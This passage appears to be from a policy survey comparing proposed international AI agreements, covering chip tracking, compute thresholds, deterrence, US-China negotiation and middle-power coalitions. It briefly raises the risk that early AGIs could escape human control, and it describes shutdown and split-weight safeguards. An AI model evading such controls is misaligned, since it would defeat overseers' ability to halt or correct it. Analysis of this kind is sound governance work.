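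Plan A's co-author estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year version of the plan well. The estimate falls to 50% for a cruder slowdown, with strict compute caps and no exemption for safety research, and to 20% for no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the 95% assumes that the deal holds. They also depend on AI systems doing most of the safety research. Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI for this an irresponsible gamble, because they think the first AGIs may be unable to solve the safety problem quickly and people may be unable to control them while they try.

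### Getting China to agree

MIRI's draft assumes that leaders will come to see superintelligence as a threat to everyone. Plan A assumes a far-sighted American president and argues that China would accept a deal because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) was published in October, soon after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. It argues that China will not agree to a pace that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to severely restrict trade to win a mutual deal.

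Their premise is a strong objection to freezing chip stocks at today's level, which would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China. It is a weaker objection to Plan A, which publishes research so that others can catch up. The threat itself is risky because China can restrict trade too. In October 2025 it announced wide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the two governments agreed to a one-year truce within weeks. Washington has also lost some of its leverage over chips, since it already restricts the best ones and Beijing has held back imports of H200s that China was allowed to buy. Trade pressure might persuade China to negotiate, but inspections need continuing cooperation, and a government that signed under threat would have more reason to cheat.

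Kokotajlo now favours a gentler approach, where the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. One possible rule would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%, and expects that China would slow down too because its developers depend on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic to international limits if feasible, and as early as possible.

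A Chinese company might still catch up with US companies, but moving ahead on its own would be harder. A domestic slowdown would therefore reduce the US lead without giving China an easy way to overtake the United States. It would also show the Chinese government that the United States was willing to make some sacrifices itself.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which does not require a signed agreement. If one country seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert action and cyberattacks, then with physical attacks on data centres if those failed. Since every major power would expect this, none would have much reason to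 seek dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments make the threat more stable by stating in advance how they would escalate, making their data centres more transparent and building them far from cities. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do not require remote sites, because inspectors or attackers could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, and many data centres are already near cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, but mainly to keep the chips away from terrorists.

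Deterrence does not require every country to join an agreement, and it could restrain a government that would never accept inspectors. But rivals must recognise a dangerous project in time and roughly agree on what counts as one. A training run for a better chatbot might look the same from outside as one for a superintelligence. Rivals might miss a hidden project, like the one under Plan A's power station, or attack a commercial data centre by mistake. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

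Governments could combine deterrence with an agreement, and the two proposals with inspections already do so to some extent. MIRI's draft permits attacks as a last resort, and Plan A deliberately leaves new data centres vulnerable to attack. An agreement with inspections also gives each government information about its rival's chips, so it has less reason to attack out of fear.

| Proposal | Who must take part | What it counts | What happens to those who refuse |
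|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | Operations in each training run, and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | They get no chips and may face sanctions, then attack if they pursue superintelligence |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then countries with major AI programmes or chip suppliers | Nearly all AI chips, and the abilities of new models | They get no new chips; a founder that defects risks losing its new data centres |
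| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | The pace of AI development | China faces trade restrictions |
| Deterrence | Nobody has to sign | Signs of a bid for dominance; advanced chips that terrorists might obtain | Rivals sabotage the project |

Plan A's supporters disagree about how much countries other than the United States and China matter. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" because none of them could do much with AI on its own. In its version, they would get access to AI and a share of the wealth but little real say in decisions. According to 80,000 Hours, the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The second version is more realistic because the plan cannot control new chips without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

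### Where the talks stand

Official talks have been far more modest than any of these proposals. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without much result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and a proposal for a dialogue on reducing AI risk followed.

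*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises both governments to limit their AI dialogue to exchanging technical best practices and not to negotiate anything like an arms control deal. They would discuss cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and reliability failures, but not export controls. The paper recommends that each side send technical experts along with its senior officials to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) similarly recommends "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan considers modest but vital.

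These limits would make talks easier to start, but talks that exclude export controls are unlikely to settle how many chips each side may have. They could still begin the process that MIRI suggests. In the first stage, the two countries would jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking the chips on its own territory. Later they would tell each other about major training runs in advance and test inspection methods together. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps.

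## Proposed agreements led by allies, suppliers and middle powers

Other governments could start an agreement without waiting for the United States and China. Some have companies that make equipment or parts needed for every advanced AI chip, and others have markets that AI developers want to sell to. Counting AI chips would overlook several of these countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy reported in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that South Korea had no publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation. Yet Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

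### Chips in exchange for regulation

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let a country import large quantities of the best AI chips only if it regulated its most powerful AI systems to an agreed standard. A new International AI Agency would write the standards and check that countries followed them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Belfield borrows the link between inspection and trade from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. A country that failed the check could regain access to chips by fixing its rules.

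The members' influence would come from the chips they make. Belfield thinks the agreement needs only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because few companies can do each step of chipmaking, and many steps have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, nuclear exporters control civilian goods that could help make a bomb, and each of these goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

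Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies log every transfer in a shared registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin.
2. Whoever last signed for a chip is responsible if it goes missing, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chip makers add security features, such as location checks or limits on how many chips a user can link together.
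4. Members stop selling advanced chips to countries that have not joined the agency.

The first three phases would strengthen existing export controls even if governments never agreed on the fourth. But the starting list of six companies leaves out AMD, Oracle and every Chinese firm.

Belfield expects the agreement to encourage smuggling, research into methods that need fewer chips, and new chip industries outside the group. In September 2024, he considered smuggling fairly insignificant and thought other countries were years or decades from making their own advanced chips. Both judgements now look too optimistic, given how many chips are smuggled into China and how many Huawei produces. The agreement would have much more influence over a country like Saudi Arabia, which wants many chips and cannot make them, than over China. Belfield predicts that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates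 would resent the restriction.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, would open membership to most states willing to accept all three commitments. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology.

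The benefits could include cheap access to AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient countries to lead in deciding what would make the deal attractive. But a country that received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to a model hosted in another country's data centre is safer for the group because the host can end it, but that also makes it worth less to the recipient.

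Each government would write the shared standards into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, as they do under international rules against money laundering. A country that broke the standards could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. That threat would deter Brazil far more than the United States, which already hosts 72% of the world's AI compute. Allies could hurt the United States by withholding Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory, but its existing chips would keep working. O'Keefe also warns that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies, or with AI they develop themselves.

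According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. This gives them a strong bargaining position with countries that have to import chips, but a weaker one with China. O'Keefe leaves open whether the agreement should admit non-democracies.

Neither plan requires members to pool their chips. A group that included the United States would have far more chips than any plausible AGI threshold from the start. The other suppliers could slow everyone's access to new chips without the United States, but they would have few of their own.

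### A joint project with control over the largest training runs

A single international project could build AGI while its members stopped anyone else from trying. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a detailed design for such a project, including a draft treaty. Forethought describes the design as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, which is a stricter definition than AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work.

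The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

Votes would be allocated according to share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for all countries that followed its rules and sell the remaining 23% to later members and companies. Companies would receive profits but no votes.

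The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so it would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. But the draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' consent. Under that draft, if companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77), enough to make major decisions alone too.

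Developers outside the project would need its approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also have to accept oversight to ensure that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries that respected the limit and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits, paid access to some models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members could buy H100s or better chips. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

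The limit is slightly above the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra and a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft by Scher and colleagues. About 80,000 H100s could reach it in a year. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a tenth of that computation, so an outsider could obey the rule and still train a system close to today's best. The project could change the limit, but it would have to lower it often as methods improved.

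Forethought's aim is also very different from MIRI's. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise fund, and would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. In return, it hopes the project would be far enough ahead to stop for a few months whenever development became dangerous.

The design includes safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures matter because the American half alone could probably keep running a finished AGI if the shutdown system failed.

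The other founders would have to persuade Washington to accept these limits. Their strongest threats would be to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, or to sell them to China. They could also close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on it. Forethought admits that such threats are very unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they expected AGI soon. However, the allies would negotiate without Taiwan, the main producer of advanced processors.

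Belfield also considers a joint project, structured more like the F-35 fighter programme, in which American allies share costs with the US government and private contractors. He ranks it above a purely private or national project for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility. The F-35 is a discouraging example, notorious for delays and high costs.

### Pressure on both superpowers

Middle powers are countries with substantial economies but much less AI capability than the United States or China. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a treaty that would let these countries press both superpowers to stop working on superintelligence. The treaty would start without either superpower, and its members would try to bring both into an inspection system like MIRI's.

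Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the inspection system did increasingly dangerous research, every member would impose the same penalties at the same time. These would begin with tighter export controls and sanctions, and could end in complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense. Announcing the penalties in advance would make them more credible, and acting together would spread any retaliation across the group.

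The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. These thresholds measure market size but not control over the chip supply. For example, India, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada, Brazil and Australia would together meet both. They could restrict sales of American AI services in a large market, but without Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, they would have much less power to stop the supply of chips. A better rule might also require some of the main chip suppliers to join.

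The most serious objection is that Washington could split the coalition. It could threaten one member with tariffs or the loss of military protection, and offer another a generous trade deal for leaving. Each departure would leave the remaining members to bear more of the retaliation. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own chip controls partly under American pressure and partly because they saw cooperation as in their interest. Washington could use the same mix to draw important suppliers away from the coalition. The treaty could impose heavy penalties on members that left, but this might also discourage governments from joining.

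In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, policy analyst Anton Leicht calls the plan honest about how much pressure would be needed, but politically impossible. He argues that it offers members "great rewards for defection" and no way to back down gradually. He also expects Americans to see it as an attempt to regulate their economy without their consent, which could weaken US support for AI safety. He would rather middle powers prepare for AI misuse and protect their own economies.

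The treaty's supporters reply that a government would hold firm if it believed superintelligence could destroy or permanently dominate its country. That is plausible, but few governments have shown they believe this. Leaders in Washington or Beijing might also accept severe economic losses for a chance to build superintelligence first if they thought it was two years away. The coalition would probably be more useful for pushing the superpowers to negotiate early than for stopping them once they were close to building it.

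Pooling the members' chips would not help with any of this, because the plan relies on trade for pressure. Pooling them would also defeat the plan's purpose if the members used the chips to train a rival system.

### Pooling chips to catch up

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle powers build frontier AI together instead of trying to restrain others. They argue that countries without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners could withdraw, or use less AI and become weaker. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the plan, whose many contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

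Pooling makes more sense for training models than for running them. The companion article *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Ten countries can share the cost of writing one book, while each prints only as many copies as it needs.

The partnership would start far behind the United States and China in compute. Abecassis and colleagues attribute about 75% of the world's AI compute to the United States, 15% to China and 5% to the European Union. Their count of H100-equivalents in known clusters as of October 2025 is 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 (Japan, Germany, France, Italy, Canada and the United Kingdom). These counts together cover less than a tenth of the chips that existed at the time, so they are a better guide to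 the groups' relative sizes than to their totals.

Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. The table shows how much computing different pools of chips could do, again assuming they run at 40% of peak speed. It counts each European chip as one H100, though newer ones would be faster. The last column is based on a run of a million H100s for 100 days, which is within the estimated range for the first AGI's final training run.

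| Pool | H100-equivalents | Astra-sized run | Run of a million H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 24,000 | 3 years | 11 years |
| Known clusters in the G7 without the United States | 79,000 | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| Five EU gigafactories | 500,000 | 54 days | 200 days |
| 5% of the world's chips, an upper limit for the EU | 2 million | 2 weeks | 50 days |

The gigafactories could therefore put their members in the range for AGI if they worked as one system. Even the 79,000 chips in known clusters are within the range that a follower might need to match Astra in a year. But a leader also needs chips for experiments and customers, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone was using more than three times as many chips as the gigafactories would have. The pool would probably be large enough to follow the leaders but not to overtake them.

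Much of this computing power would not be available, because scientists already use Jupiter and many of the other chips in Europe belong to companies with their own customers. The gigafactories are also late. Abecassis and colleagues expected them by 2027, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun. The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December 2025, the Texas site was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200s, while the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals.

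Money is another obstacle. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. The EU's commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for about one such cluster. If the final training run were a tenth of research spending, as it was at OpenAI in 2024, staying at the frontier in 2028 would cost over $60 billion a year.

The plan's supporters hope to need less compute by focusing on better algorithms and reliability. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who left for American laboratories and may not want to return.

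Other analysts doubt the effort is worthwhile. An article in Forethought's newsletter advises middle powers against developing frontier AI because catching up with the United States looks so hard. It suggests they seek influence instead through factories, robots and semiconductors, which powerful AI would make more valuable. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, agrees that middle powers are badly prepared to compete, but argues that a country seeking real independence has to try anyway. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more modest goal of cooperating to keep a meaningful choice of technology.

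The partnership would still depend on the United States. According to a note in the blueprint, access to computing power means, in practice, access to American-produced chips. The partnership's influence would come from the chips its members owned, and unless they first built their own chip industry, Washington could slow the project by refusing export licences for replacement or additional chips.

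If the partnership succeeded, it would also make a halt harder to negotiate, because the United States and China would have to include another group capable of building AGI. Its members would have more say in writing the rules, but they would also have more to lose by stopping.

### Hosting data centres for a coalition of democracies

The Carnegie proposal by Phillips-Robins and colleagues keeps the United States at the centre of a coalition of democracies, which would aim to keep its members' AI development ahead of China's. Members would build data centres in one another's countries, invest together and secure the supply of chips and minerals. The coalition would be a loose network without a formal structure or full agreement on AI policy. Members could agree on safety standards and shared research, but the proposal would not limit how many chips anyone owned or what they could train.

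An estimated 75% of the world's advanced AI compute is in the United States, with 14% in China and less than 5% in the EU. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic.

The United States could pass an AGI threshold without its allies' chips, but it would need their land, electricity and money to keep expanding, because American power grids are struggling and local opposition to data centres is growing. Adding the allies and India would nearly triple the group's electricity generation. Spreading the data centres out would also reduce the danger from attacks like those in March 2026, when Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

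Hosting data centres would give the allies some influence, but much less than ownership would. A government can tax and inspect a foreign company's data centre on its territory, but that does not automatically give it the power to decide which models the company trains there. A model running locally will also soon be out of date if its developer stops sending updates.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare host countries' possible influence to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would matter if its hosts could credibly threaten to switch it off. A shutdown could hurt businesses that rely on those data centres, but it would do much less to stop a developer from building AGI, since the United States would still have about 29 million H100-equivalents at home. OPEC also had a far stronger position in the 1970s, when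 its members produced about half of the world's oil.

The coalition would make a participation threshold harder to apply. A 100-megawatt data centre, the size Carnegie uses in its financial model, holds about 90,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. A country with two such data centres would exceed a threshold of 100,000 if the agreement counted chips by location, even if American companies owned and used all the chips.

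Governments have so far shown more interest in building capacity than in restricting it. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative aims to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. Canada has chosen to develop its own capacity, pass narrower laws and join coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports growing interest in cooperation and recommends that Britain support it. In October, Canadian foreign-policy experts called for a Middle Power Charter that would commit Canada and the EU to defend their independence and work together on essential technologies, according to Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026).
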